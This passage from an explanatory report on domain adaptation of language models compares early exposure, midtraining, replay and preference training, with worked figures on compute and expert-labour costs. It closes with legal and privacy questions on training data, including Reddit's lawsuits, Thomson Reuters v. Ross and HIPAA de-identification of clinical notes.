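where $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $\delta$ is the share that comes from the domain and $D$ is the size of the collection. With a share of 5%, this is 200 billion × 0.05 ÷ 300 million, or about 33 passes. With 2%, it is about 13.

The table compares these models with ones that trained on the domain text only at the end. The third column shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens the new method needed to reach the ordinary method's final loss. The last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary one-billion- and three-billion-parameter models the new method closed.

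| Domain | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

For music, about 114 billion pretraining tokens were as effective as 200 billion. The reductions in loss were small, but with a 2% share of domain text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. The models also forgot less general knowledge in the final stage, apparently because they had less left to learn.

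Chemistry gained least, and the team thinks this is because chemistry texts resemble ordinary web text more than the other two collections do. A separate test on English-to-Japanese translation supports this explanation. The benefit of adding translated sentences early rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the pretraining text fell from 10% to 0.1%.

A small model is also cheaper to run. The team estimates that pretraining a one-billion-parameter model in this way costs more than fine-tuning an existing three-billion-parameter one, but that the lower running cost makes up the difference after about one trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A hospital chatbot that gave 10,000 answers a day would take about 270 years to reach that total, so the saving matters only to companies with a very large number of users. It also depends on the small model being as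 good as the larger one, which was true only for proofs.

Most organisations can't alter pretraining, because they start from a model that another company has already pretrained. A hospital could pretrain its own small model and include medical text from the start, but that is unlikely to make up for having far less training data than leading open models, which have trained on many trillions of tokens.

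### When repetition starts to hurt

The best share of domain text depends on how long pretraining lasts. On the music collection, a share of 10% gave the lowest loss in runs under 30 billion tokens. In longer runs, the model began to overfit, memorising the training passages and getting worse at predicting new ones. A share of 5% then worked better, and beyond about 240 billion tokens, 2% was best.

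Researchers often describe such trends with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the amount of training. The usual formulas can only fall as training continues, so they miss overfitting. The team fixed this by adding a second term:

$$L_{\text{test}}(T)=\underbrace{A\,T^{-a}+C}_{\text{loss on the training text}}+\underbrace{B\,T^{\,b}}_{\text{gap between training and new text}}$$

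The first part falls and the second grows as training goes on. $A$ is fixed, while $a$, $b$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the share of domain text. In an invented example with $T$ in billions of tokens, $A$ is 2, $C$ is 1, $B$ is 0.01 and both exponents are 0.5. The loss on new text is then 1.35 after 50 billion tokens, 1.28 after 200 billion and 1.35 again after 800 billion, so training past 200 billion tokens raises the loss.

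The team fitted the formula to runs with shares of up to 5% and used it to predict, correctly, that at 10% the model would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. A developer could therefore use a few trial runs to choose a share instead of testing every option at full length.

Repetition becomes a problem much sooner with smaller collections. With 3 million tokens of music, a share of only 0.1% means 67 passes through the collection in a full run, and in long runs early mixing could do more harm than good. With 30 million tokens, the team got better results by pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and adding the music at 1% for the last 20 billion, or about seven passes. For the 3-million-token collection, even this late addition repeated the data too much.

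A hospital's own protocols probably contain fewer than 30 million tokens. Rewriting them in many forms, as EntiGraph does, might make early mixing more practical, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Mixing or switching

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* compares two ways of adding specialised text partway through pretraining. Its models trained on 128 billion tokens in total. In one version, code made up 20% of the text from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. In another, the model trained on general text for 83 billion tokens and then on code alone. The researchers fine-tuned every model on Python functions and measured its loss. These are the losses for a model with 160 million parameters, where lower is better.

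| Text used in pretraining | Loss on Python | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from early on | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| General text, then code alone | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mixture was better on both measures, and it also beat the switch in mathematics and in a smaller model. By the numbers above, it did better with about half as much code (about 23 billion tokens, compared with about 45 billion). However, the mixture also started much earlier than the switch, so this comparison can't separate the effect of mixing from that of timing.

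Another test separately varied when mixing in code began and how much code the mixture contained. When mixing began early in training, 80% code gave the best results. When it began at 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%. Someone adapting a finished model adds domain text even later, which is a reason to try modest shares first.

The added text also had to match the task. In a one-billion-parameter model, adding code reduced the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while adding general instruction examples left it unchanged.

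The paper offers a mathematical explanation of why a better starting point reduces forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on general text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. The rise in $J_P$ during fine-tuning can't exceed

$$-\eta\sum_{k}\nabla J_P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\;+\;L\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{*}\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\theta_k$ is the model after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the general loss, and $J_T^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss on the new data. Each gradient $\nabla J$ points in the direction that increases its loss fastest. The first term lowers the limit when the two gradients point roughly the same way, because a step that helps with the new data then also helps with general text, and raises it when they conflict.

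The second term depends on how much the model still has to learn. Earlier training on similar text lowers $J_T(\theta_0)$ and so lowers the limit. This fits the results from specialised pretraining, where models with early exposure forgot less. However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, and it assumes a simpler training procedure than developers use.

### General text that improves the domain

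Developers who can change only the last stage of training can still use replay, usually to limit forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the target task.

The researchers trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain (mathematics, code or instruction examples). They varied the share of general web text in the final stage and shortened the first stage to keep the total the same. They reported the result as data efficiency, which is how many times more target data the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss.

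The best share of general text gave a data efficiency of 1.87 for instruction examples, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. At that share, 4 million tokens of instruction examples were as useful as about 7.5 million.

Mixing general text into fine-tuning can, surprisingly, improve a model's performance on the target task. Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons. A model easily overfits a small dataset, and general text may counteract this. They also saw some instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which the general text slightly reduced.

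Changing the learning rate helped more than replay did. In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate falls close to zero at the end of pretraining, then rises again for the new data. Kotha and Liang instead used one continuous schedule and lowered the rate only in the last tenth of training. This multiplied data efficiency by 9.9 for code, 6.4 for mathematics and 2.8 for instruction examples. Replay multiplied it by a further 1.5 to 2.1. Companies usually release a model only after its learning rate has fallen, so Kotha and Liang ask them to publish a version from before the fall too.

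They also tested replay on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in one test fine-tuning it on recordings of people completing tasks on websites. Without replay, it predicted 32.86% of the actions correctly, and adding general instruction examples improved this by up to 4.5%. Adding recordings from a different web-browsing dataset helped less, so the benefit didn't come simply from more browsing data.

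In the other test, they trained the model on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of a major web collection. Adding general web text improved the model's accuracy on common-sense questions in Basque by up to 2%. Both gains are modest, and replay takes extra computing time. If half the training text is general, the model needs twice as many steps to get through the same amount of domain text.

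Replay and early exposure to the target data partly substitute for each other. Kotha and Liang found that replay helped most when the first stage of training included none of the target data. For code, replay stopped helping once three quarters of the target data had been moved into the first stage. The best combination of the two raised data efficiency for instruction examples to 4.8 times, compared with 2.06 times for replay alone. For code, the combination was no better than replay alone.

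That last result doesn't fully agree with the findings on specialised pretraining, where the domain least like web text gained most from early exposure, and replaying 10% general text couldn't make up for missing that exposure. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, code was the domain least like the general text, but it gained nothing further from early exposure. Their target datasets were about 75 times smaller and their pretraining runs 50 times shorter, so the difference could come from scale, the choice of domains or both.

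### Adjusting replay during training

A fixed share of general text wastes effort on things the model isn't forgetting. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the share change during training. Their program scores each candidate passage by comparing the model's current loss on it with the loss of a reference model:

$$\rho(x)=\ell_{\text{current}}(x)-\ell_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

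For domain text, the reference is a copy of the model already trained on that domain alone, so a high score means the current model still has a lot to learn from the passage. For general text, the reference is the original model, so a high score means the current model has got worse at predicting the passage. The program gathers twice as many passages as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores. In this invented example from legal training, it has room for two of four passages.

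| Passage | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Contract clause | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| News article in French | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The program would select the judgment and the French article. At the start of training, every general passage scores zero because the model hasn't changed yet, so domain text fills nearly the whole batch. The program adds general text as the model begins to forget.

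Thede and colleagues tested this on legal and German text. With a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, they compared it with a fixed 10% replay share that gave the same loss on legal text. General loss rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for the fixed share, and scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

In the German run, general text ended up as 24% of the total, and the program selected it mostly from the subjects the model was forgetting. When the share of general text was fixed at 17%, performance still fell most on the subjects where it would have fallen most without replay. The new method more than halved those differences between subjects.

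The method worked less well with Qwen3.5. Its pretraining data is not public, so Thede and colleagues used NVIDIA's data instead. The method still reduced the rise in general loss, from 0.075 to 0.031 in one legal comparison, but its advantage over fixed replay on general tests was smaller. Most developers who adapt someone else's model will also lack its pretraining data.

The researchers point out that their method needs only one run, while finding a good fixed share takes several. But it needs a separate domain model as the reference, and the program has to score twice as many passages as it uses. For someone with a small budget, trying two or three fixed shares may be just as practical.

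### Text, instructions and preferences in finance

In *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on a combination of plain text, instruction data and preference pairs to produce a finance model called Llama-Fin.

Each kind of data was first tried separately. Training on documents taught the model financial concepts but made it noticeably worse at following instructions and at general knowledge. Instruction examples caused little forgetting, but the model struggled with kinds of task the examples didn't cover. Preference pairs caused the least forgetting and mainly improved reasoning.

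Ke and colleagues trained on documents and instructions at the same time, which is possible because the two have such similar loss functions. They had collected about 8 billion tokens of text, including material from 70 financial websites, and about 3 million instruction examples. They cut the text to match the amount of instruction data and also included general text and general instructions.

The preference pairs came next. They were based on about 32,000 prompts from study materials for the CFA exams, which financial analysts take. The model wrote solutions, and a second language model judged them. Some pairs contrasted a correct solution with an incorrect one. For others, the judge found the first wrong step in a solution and corrected it.

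Suppose a company earns $12 million, owes $2 million in dividends on preferred shares and has 5 million ordinary shares. Earnings per ordinary share are (12 − 2) ÷ 5, or $2.00. If the model leaves out the dividends and divides 12 by 5, it gets $2.40. The pair would contain the question, any correct steps before the mistake and the words "What is the next step?" The preferred response would subtract the dividends, and the rejected one would divide straight away. Unlike a comparison of two whole solutions, a pair like this identifies the exact step where the model went wrong.

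| Test | Original model | After text and instructions | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder CFA questions | 34.4% | 35.6% | 55.6% |
| Easier CFA questions | 60.6% | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| Judging the tone of financial news | 73.1% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Knowledge of finance | 65.7% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat quality, out of 10 | 7.88 | 7.29 | 7.36 |

The joint stage produced nearly all of the improvement in judging news, a task that resembled some of the instruction examples. The preference pairs produced most of the improvement on CFA questions, but they came from CFA study materials, so they were most likely to help on that exam. Based on the percentages, the harder test appears to have had only 90 questions, in which case the 20-point gain is 18 questions.

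Scores on the test of financial knowledge didn't improve. Ke and colleagues suspect that the text taught useful concepts that the test doesn't cover. Chat quality fell in the joint stage and barely recovered, so mixing in instructions and general data limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

The preference stage also lowered some scores sharply. Accuracy at predicting which travel insurance customers would make a claim rose from 6.4% in the original model to 98.5% after the joint stage, then fell to 41.5% after the preference stage. Ke and colleagues think explicit reasoning may not help with simple predictions like this one. The 98.5% may also be misleading, because such claims are usually rare and a model could score very high by always predicting that nobody will claim.

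Forgetting can also happen within the domain. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow set of finance examples improved some financial skills but weakened others the model already had. Self-distillation and merging the adapted model with the original both reduced this forgetting. A developer who tests only the trained skill and a few general abilities could miss it.

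### What each ingredient did for a French model

The French defence study by Rousseau and colleagues shows the effect of adding one type of training data at a time. They made six versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already followed instructions. They trained all six on instruction examples, after first training some on defence documents, with or without newspaper articles. GPT-4o-mini graded the summaries from 0 to 5. In the table, "the extra examples" are examples about acronyms and translations, and some that needed long answers.

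| Training data | Summaries | Factual questions | Acronyms | Following instructions in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 5.6% | 3.9% | 51.9% |
| Generated examples | 3.93 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 54.0% |
| Generated and extra examples | 3.86 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 48.5% |
| Defence documents, then the same examples | 2.10 | 10.3% | 10.9% | 43.8% |
| Defence documents and news, then the same examples | 2.66 | 13.2% | 15.6% | 43.4% |
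| As above, with examples based on news | 2.58 | 12.0% | 14.8% | 41.3% |
| As above, with general examples in French | 3.66 | 11.3% | 14.8% | 53.6% |

Training on the defence documents improved factual recall but badly damaged the summaries, as the models often wrote too much or repeated themselves in a loop. The news articles then raised accuracy on factual questions by a further 2.9 percentage points, even though the questions came from the defence documents. Related text from another source can evidently help a model learn a field's facts, perhaps because it presents some of them differently.

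The last row is the most useful for a developer. Rousseau and colleagues added 5,891 general examples, less than 5% of the instruction examples and about 10% of their tokens. This brought summaries and instruction-following back above the original model's level but lowered the score on factual questions by 0.7 points. The general examples included tasks unrelated to defence, such as coding, so variety may have mattered more than subject.

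The acronym test had only 128 questions, and the test summaries came from the same process as the training examples, which favours the adapted models. The document stage used ten times the learning rate of the instruction stage. A lower rate might have done less damage, so the table doesn't show how harmful the documents themselves are.

### Which skills are set before fine-tuning

Both of these projects started from models that could already answer questions. Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, studied an earlier stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on different mixtures of plain text and instruction examples in English and Japanese. The instruction examples totalled more than 90 billion tokens and covered code, mathematics, reasoning and general tasks. Kodama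 and Oda then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about a million further examples.

More instruction data in the middle stage generally led to better answers after fine-tuning. The biggest improvement came from raising its share from zero to 20%, and going beyond 80% added little. Raising the share of examples for one skill to about half also improved that skill, but going from half to all of the data usually didn't.

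Kodama and Oda conclude that coding ability is mostly settled before fine-tuning, while mathematics and reasoning continue to improve during it. When the middle stage used equal amounts of each kind of example, fine-tuning raised the scores.

| Skill | Improvement in English | Improvement in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 7% |
| Mathematics | 24% | 16% |
| Reasoning | 26% | 36% |

The pattern is clear in Japanese and weaker in English, where coding still improved by 17%. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning added only 1% in English because the middle stage had already included that test's training questions.

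Fine-tuning couldn't always make up for a missing skill. Models whose middle-stage examples were all code improved by only 1% on English reasoning, but by 34% on Japanese reasoning. Kodama and Oda used the same fine-tuning data for every model in these comparisons, and more reasoning examples in that data might have closed the gap.

Some learning also transferred between languages. Models trained on both languages did better on several English tests than models trained only on English examples, but reasoning in English still required English examples. An organisation that works in two languages may therefore benefit from training on both, even if most of its users write in one.

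Some developers use the middle stage to prepare for a very light final stage. In one method described earlier, the model practises using the knowledge during the document stage, so it doesn't have to learn how to apply facts and how to format answers at the same time. The method uses self-distillation to limit forgetting. It resembles Ke and colleagues' joint training, except that it teaches the answer format last.

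### Comparing the experiments

The finance and defence studies both show that training on documents alone can damage a model's ability to answer, which may partly explain why so many medical models failed to beat the general models they came from. They also show that instruction examples can repair much of the damage, especially when the examples cover varied tasks. Ke and colleagues used these examples alongside the documents, while Rousseau and colleagues used them afterwards. The two projects differ in model, language, learning rate and amount of data, so their results don't show which order is better.

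No single proportion is best for every stage either. Kodama and Oda's 80% is the share of instruction examples in a stage meant to teach models to answer. The 24% in Thede and colleagues' German run is the share of general text in a stage meant to teach a language. Rousseau and colleagues needed less than 5% general examples because their model had already learned to follow instructions and only had to recover that skill. A developer who uses any of these figures in a different kind of stage has little reason to expect the same result.

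The experiments also used different measures. The work on specialised pretraining, mixing and replay relied mainly on loss, while the finance and defence studies used exams and graded answers. The German medical experiments showed that these two kinds of measure can improve at different rates. Model size is another obstacle. Kotha and Liang's largest gains came from a model with 150 million parameters. Their gains at 8 billion were much smaller, although they measured accuracy there instead of loss.

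None of these experiments tested whether replay keeps a model refusing dangerous requests, which needs examples of its own.

A developer with a finished open model and a modest budget could reasonably start by mixing the documents with instruction examples, including some general material in both, and leaving preference pairs until last. Saving a copy of the model after each stage is also worthwhile. Kakimoto and Yanagisawa, in *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents*, followed an 8-billion-parameter model through three phases of training and found that each test score peaked in a different phase. The last version was therefore not the best for every task, and a developer who had kept only that version would have had to repeat the training to recover the others.

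## What each source costs, and who has the right to use it

The cost of a data source includes acquiring, cleaning, labelling and training on the data. Which of these costs the most differs from source to source.

| Source | Acquiring | Cleaning and checking | Labelling | Usually the largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Free, or a licence fee | Filtering, removing duplicates | None | Training, unless the text needs a licence |
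| Forum votes | Free, or a licence fee | Pairing answers, correcting for page position | Readers have already voted | The licence, or else cleaning |
| Posts and chat logs | A licence fee, or free from the developer's own service | Removing junk and private details | A model sorts the feedback | Cleaning |
| Expert answers | Experts' time | A second expert's review | None | Experts' time |
| Preference labels and rubrics | A model writes the responses cheaply | Resolving disagreements | Experts' time | Experts' time |
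| Generated questions and answers | A model's running cost | Expert review of a sample | None | Expert review |

### Computing time

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The time on one graphics processor (GPU) is therefore roughly

$$\text{GPU-hours}=\frac{6ND}{3600\,F\,u}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, $F$ is the GPU's top speed in operations per second and $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For an H100, a GPU that NVIDIA makes for AI work, $F$ is about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or about 340 hours on one H100 at 40% efficiency.

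Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. Those 340 hours cost about $1,000 at $3 an hour, the rate assumed in all the estimates below. They would cost about $700 at $2 an hour and about $1,350 at $4.

*Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of earlier projects that used continued pretraining. The table shows the formula's results for some of them, as if each had run on H100s at 40% efficiency.

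| Model and field | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateGPT, climate | 7 billion | 4.2 billion | 124 | $370 |
| HEAL, medicine | 13 billion | 14.9 billion | 820 | $2,400 |
| SaulLM-7B, law | 7 billion | 30 billion | 880 | $2,700 |
| MediTron, medicine | 70 billion | 46.7 billion | 13,800 | $41,000 |
| Me-LLaMA, medicine | 70 billion | 129 billion | 38,000 | $114,000 |

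Cleaning data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a developer uses an 8-billion-parameter model to filter general web text, keeping the tenth that is most medical. To get 10 billion tokens, the model has to process 100 billion. This takes only two operations per parameter per token, but it still adds up to about 1,100 GPU-hours, over three times as many as training on the tokens that are kept. A classifier with 100 million parameters could do the filtering in about 14 GPU-hours, so it makes sense to filter with small models.

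### What eBay spent

eBay's adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B is a useful check on the formula because the company published its computing time. Herold and Khadivi, in *Scaling Large Language Models for e-Commerce*, report that training on one trillion tokens took about 340,000 GPU-hours, or around a month on 480 H100s. The formula gives 295,000 hours at 40% efficiency, and matches eBay's figure at 35%. Renting that much time at $3 an hour would cost about $1 million, although eBay used its own hardware.

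The formula is less accurate for the original training of the Llama models. Meta reports 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter one, each trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives only 4.4 million and 0.5 million. It leaves out the extra work of handling long texts, and Meta's runs may also have been less efficient, so the formula's estimate is best treated as a minimum.

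Trial runs add to the cost. To choose a learning rate, Herold and colleagues ran the full trillion-token training of Llama 3.0 8B three times. By the formula, each run took about 34,000 GPU-hours, so renting the GPUs for all three would cost about $300,000. They chose the share of e-commerce text much more cheaply, with four runs of about 30 billion tokens each.

The extra tokens in the longer run improved the smaller model only slightly at e-commerce. With half the text from e-commerce, training on 30 billion tokens raised its average score on eBay's e-commerce tests from 45.9 to 57.5, at an estimated cost of $3,000. Training on a trillion tokens raised it to 59.9, for about $100,000. The longer run also reduced general ability more, with the score falling from 44.1 to 42.0, compared with 43.3 after the short run. The 70-billion-parameter model, however, kept improving at e-commerce throughout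 its training.

The final models, based on Llama 3.1, show why a company might pay for this. The e-commerce column gives the average score on five English tests, such as choosing the price at which an item sold.

| Model | E-commerce tests | Difficult general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 46.2 | 17.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, adapted | 58.9 | 12.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, original | 53.1 | 29.7 |
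| 70 billion parameters, adapted | 65.2 | 28.7 |

The adapted small model beat the original large one on e-commerce tests and needs only about a ninth of the computation per token to run. For a company that processes billions of listings, that saving could soon exceed the cost of training. In the specialised pretraining experiment, breaking even took about a trillion tokens of use. However, eBay designed the tests around listings like those in its training text, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. The small model also lost over a quarter of its score on the difficult general tests.

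eBay had another advantage in that most of its e-commerce text came from listings and reviews on its own site. A company without such a site would have to buy similar text or find it on the web.

### What $100,000 buys from experts

Fortune reported in January 2026 that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, was advertising average pay of $86 an hour. At that rate, $100,000 buys about 1,160 hours. The number of items this produces depends on how long each one takes, and the times below are assumptions.

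| Item | Time | Cost of each | Number for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label on two short answers | 5 minutes | $7.17 | 13,950 |
| Written answer to a question | 30 minutes | $43 | 2,330 |
| Rubric with about ten criteria | 1 hour | $86 | 1,160 |
| Long case with several documents | 3 hours | $258 | 390 |

These figures leave out the vendor's margin. If the vendor keeps $30 of every $100 the developer pays, the budget buys about 1,630 written answers or 9,770 labels. If four experts judged every pair, as in *TASTE*, the 9,770 labels would cover about 2,440 pairs.

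Pay varies widely with the work. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites a range of about $1 to $50 an hour for all kinds of data annotation, based on 2023 reporting. Mercor's average is well above that range, and scarce specialists can charge even more. If a kidney specialist charged $200 an hour, $100,000 would buy 1,000 written answers at half an hour each, before the vendor's margin. HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would cost about $420,000 at $86 an hour and six minutes each.

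Training on this data requires very little spending on computing. If the 2,330 questions and answers average 400 tokens each and an 8-billion-parameter model goes through them three times, then by the formula training takes under six minutes on one H100 and costs about 28 cents. Loading the model and repeating the run with different settings would cost more, but still very little next to $100,000. A developer can therefore afford many experiments on expert data, such as training on half the answers to see whether the other half added anything.

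Using preference labels for reinforcement learning can require more computation, but the labels are still likely to be the main expense in a small project.

### If the writers of training text were paid

Paying experts to write documents for continued pretraining would be prohibitively expensive. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, they estimated that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training for most models, and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

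On the same assumptions, writing the 10 billion tokens in the first example (about 7.5 billion words) would cost $16 million, while training on them costs about $1,000. At $86 an hour, the writing would cost about $360 million, and that still assumes typing speed, at which no specialist could write a clinical guideline. Kandpal and Raffel's method gives a value of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

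These figures show how much work goes into training text, but they don't establish a fair price for using it. A publisher can license the same textbook to many developers, and most authors originally wrote for other readers, so a licence can cost far less than the writing did. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should still pay, and they suggest royalties as an alternative to payment in advance. The estimated cost of the text exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten model-training organisations they examined, and exceeded total annual revenue for three.

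They also set out the case against payment. A programmer who learns from a blog post and then earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing, and on this view a model that learns from the post is no different. Compulsory payment could also leave only the richest companies able to train models. The disagreement is largely about whether training is more like a person's reading or a company's use of raw material, which a cost estimate can't settle. Payment would also be hard to arrange because most web pages don't record their author in a form that a program can read, let alone how to pay them.

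### Generated text

Generated text costs very little and is getting cheaper. In 2024, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, then among OpenAI's strongest models, to write 455 million tokens for EntiGraph. By 2026, Han and colleagues were generating useful training text with an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on one GPU. If an H100 running such a model produces 5,000 tokens a second by generating many texts at once, writing 455 million tokens takes about 25 hours and costs $76.

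Checking the text costs more than generating it. On the same assumptions, generating 100,000 questions and answers of 400 tokens each would cost about $7. Having a pharmacist review 300 of them at five minutes each would cost $2,150, and having experts write all 100,000 at half an hour each would cost $4.3 million. A developer could therefore discard nine out of ten generated examples and still save a great deal, provided the program that filters them keeps the good ones. The subtly wrong ibuprofen answer shows that it may not.

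### Reddit's licences and lawsuits

A developer who can download text doesn't necessarily have the right to train on it. Reddit sells access to its posts, and its accounts give a rough idea of what the posts are worth. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) cites the company's letter to shareholders, which reports total revenue of $895 million for the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026) reports that $847 million of that came from advertising. Data licensing is only part of the remaining 5%, so it can't have earned more than about $48 million in the quarter.

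Reddit is also suing companies that it accuses of taking posts without permission. It alleges that Anthropic used bots to collect posts for training its Claude models. Reddit based its case on state law, including breach of contract and interference with its equipment, rather than copyright (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright dispute and moved it to a federal court. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to a state court in San Francisco.

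American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", but fair use is not a defence to a claim that someone broke a website's terms. A developer could therefore be entitled to copy a post under copyright law and still be liable for breaking the website's terms to get it.

Thompson's order decides only which court hears the case. She wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer in full. Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain".

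The other case concerns posts that reached an AI company indirectly. Reddit accuses SerpApi, a data-scraping company, of taking its posts from Google's search results and selling them to Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. A federal judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss most of the case in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The case was still in progress in November, and no court has decided whether the companies broke the law. For now, a developer who buys forum data from an intermediary should ask how the intermediary got it.

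Some conversational data carries less of this risk. Kandpal and Raffel point out that WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations collected. They also list several collections of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed, the largest of which contain trillions of words. A developer could search these collections for passages from a particular field, although the collections differ considerably from ordinary web text.

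### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The most important American ruling for developers of specialised models concerns Ross Intelligence, which wanted to build a legal search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. The judgments were free of copyright, but Ross also needed examples of which passages answered which questions. The appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes how Ross got them.

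Ross hired a company to write roughly 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court judgments, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The passage labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross was in effect training on expert work that a competitor had already paid for.

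The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original judgments. He found that for 2,243 of them, the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the judgment, that the writers must have copied the headnote. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision that copyright protected these headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

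The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters is the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross, which closed in early 2021, asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, and Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

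Commentators disagree about the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection is serious for headnotes, because an accurate summary of a legal rule has to stay close to the rule. Writing for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan expects the reasoning to matter for generative AI too (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). But Ross's program only retrieved existing passages, so a developer whose model writes new text could argue that its use is more transformative.

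The ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. It is still particularly relevant to specialised models, because the best-organised material in a field often belongs to a company that sells it to the same professionals who would use the model. A medical chatbot trained on a subscription drug reference and sold to pharmacists as a replacement for it would resemble Ross much more than a general chatbot does.

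Developers can reduce the risk by starting from the free material and paying experts to write their own questions. If each question takes half an hour at $86 an hour, replacing the 2,243 disputed questions would cost about $96,000.

### Clinical notes

Medical models trained on journal articles seem to lack the kind of text found in hospital notes, but privacy law limits its use. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital share notes freely once it has removed identifying details. The hospital can delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, record numbers and all dates more precise than a year, provided it does not know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

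Deleting identifiers can remove useful medicine. Take this invented note:

> 14 March. Mrs Alvarez, 92, former mayor. On a diuretic. Started ibuprofen 9 March for back pain. Creatinine has doubled.

Creatinine is a substance in the blood whose level rises when the kidneys fail. If the hospital deletes the dates, a model can't learn that the kidney injury followed five days of ibuprofen, but replacing them with "day 1" and "day 6" preserves the interval. The law also requires the hospital to replace the patient's age with "90 or over". A program that looks for names and numbers might make all these changes but leave in "former mayor", which could identify the patient to anyone in the town.

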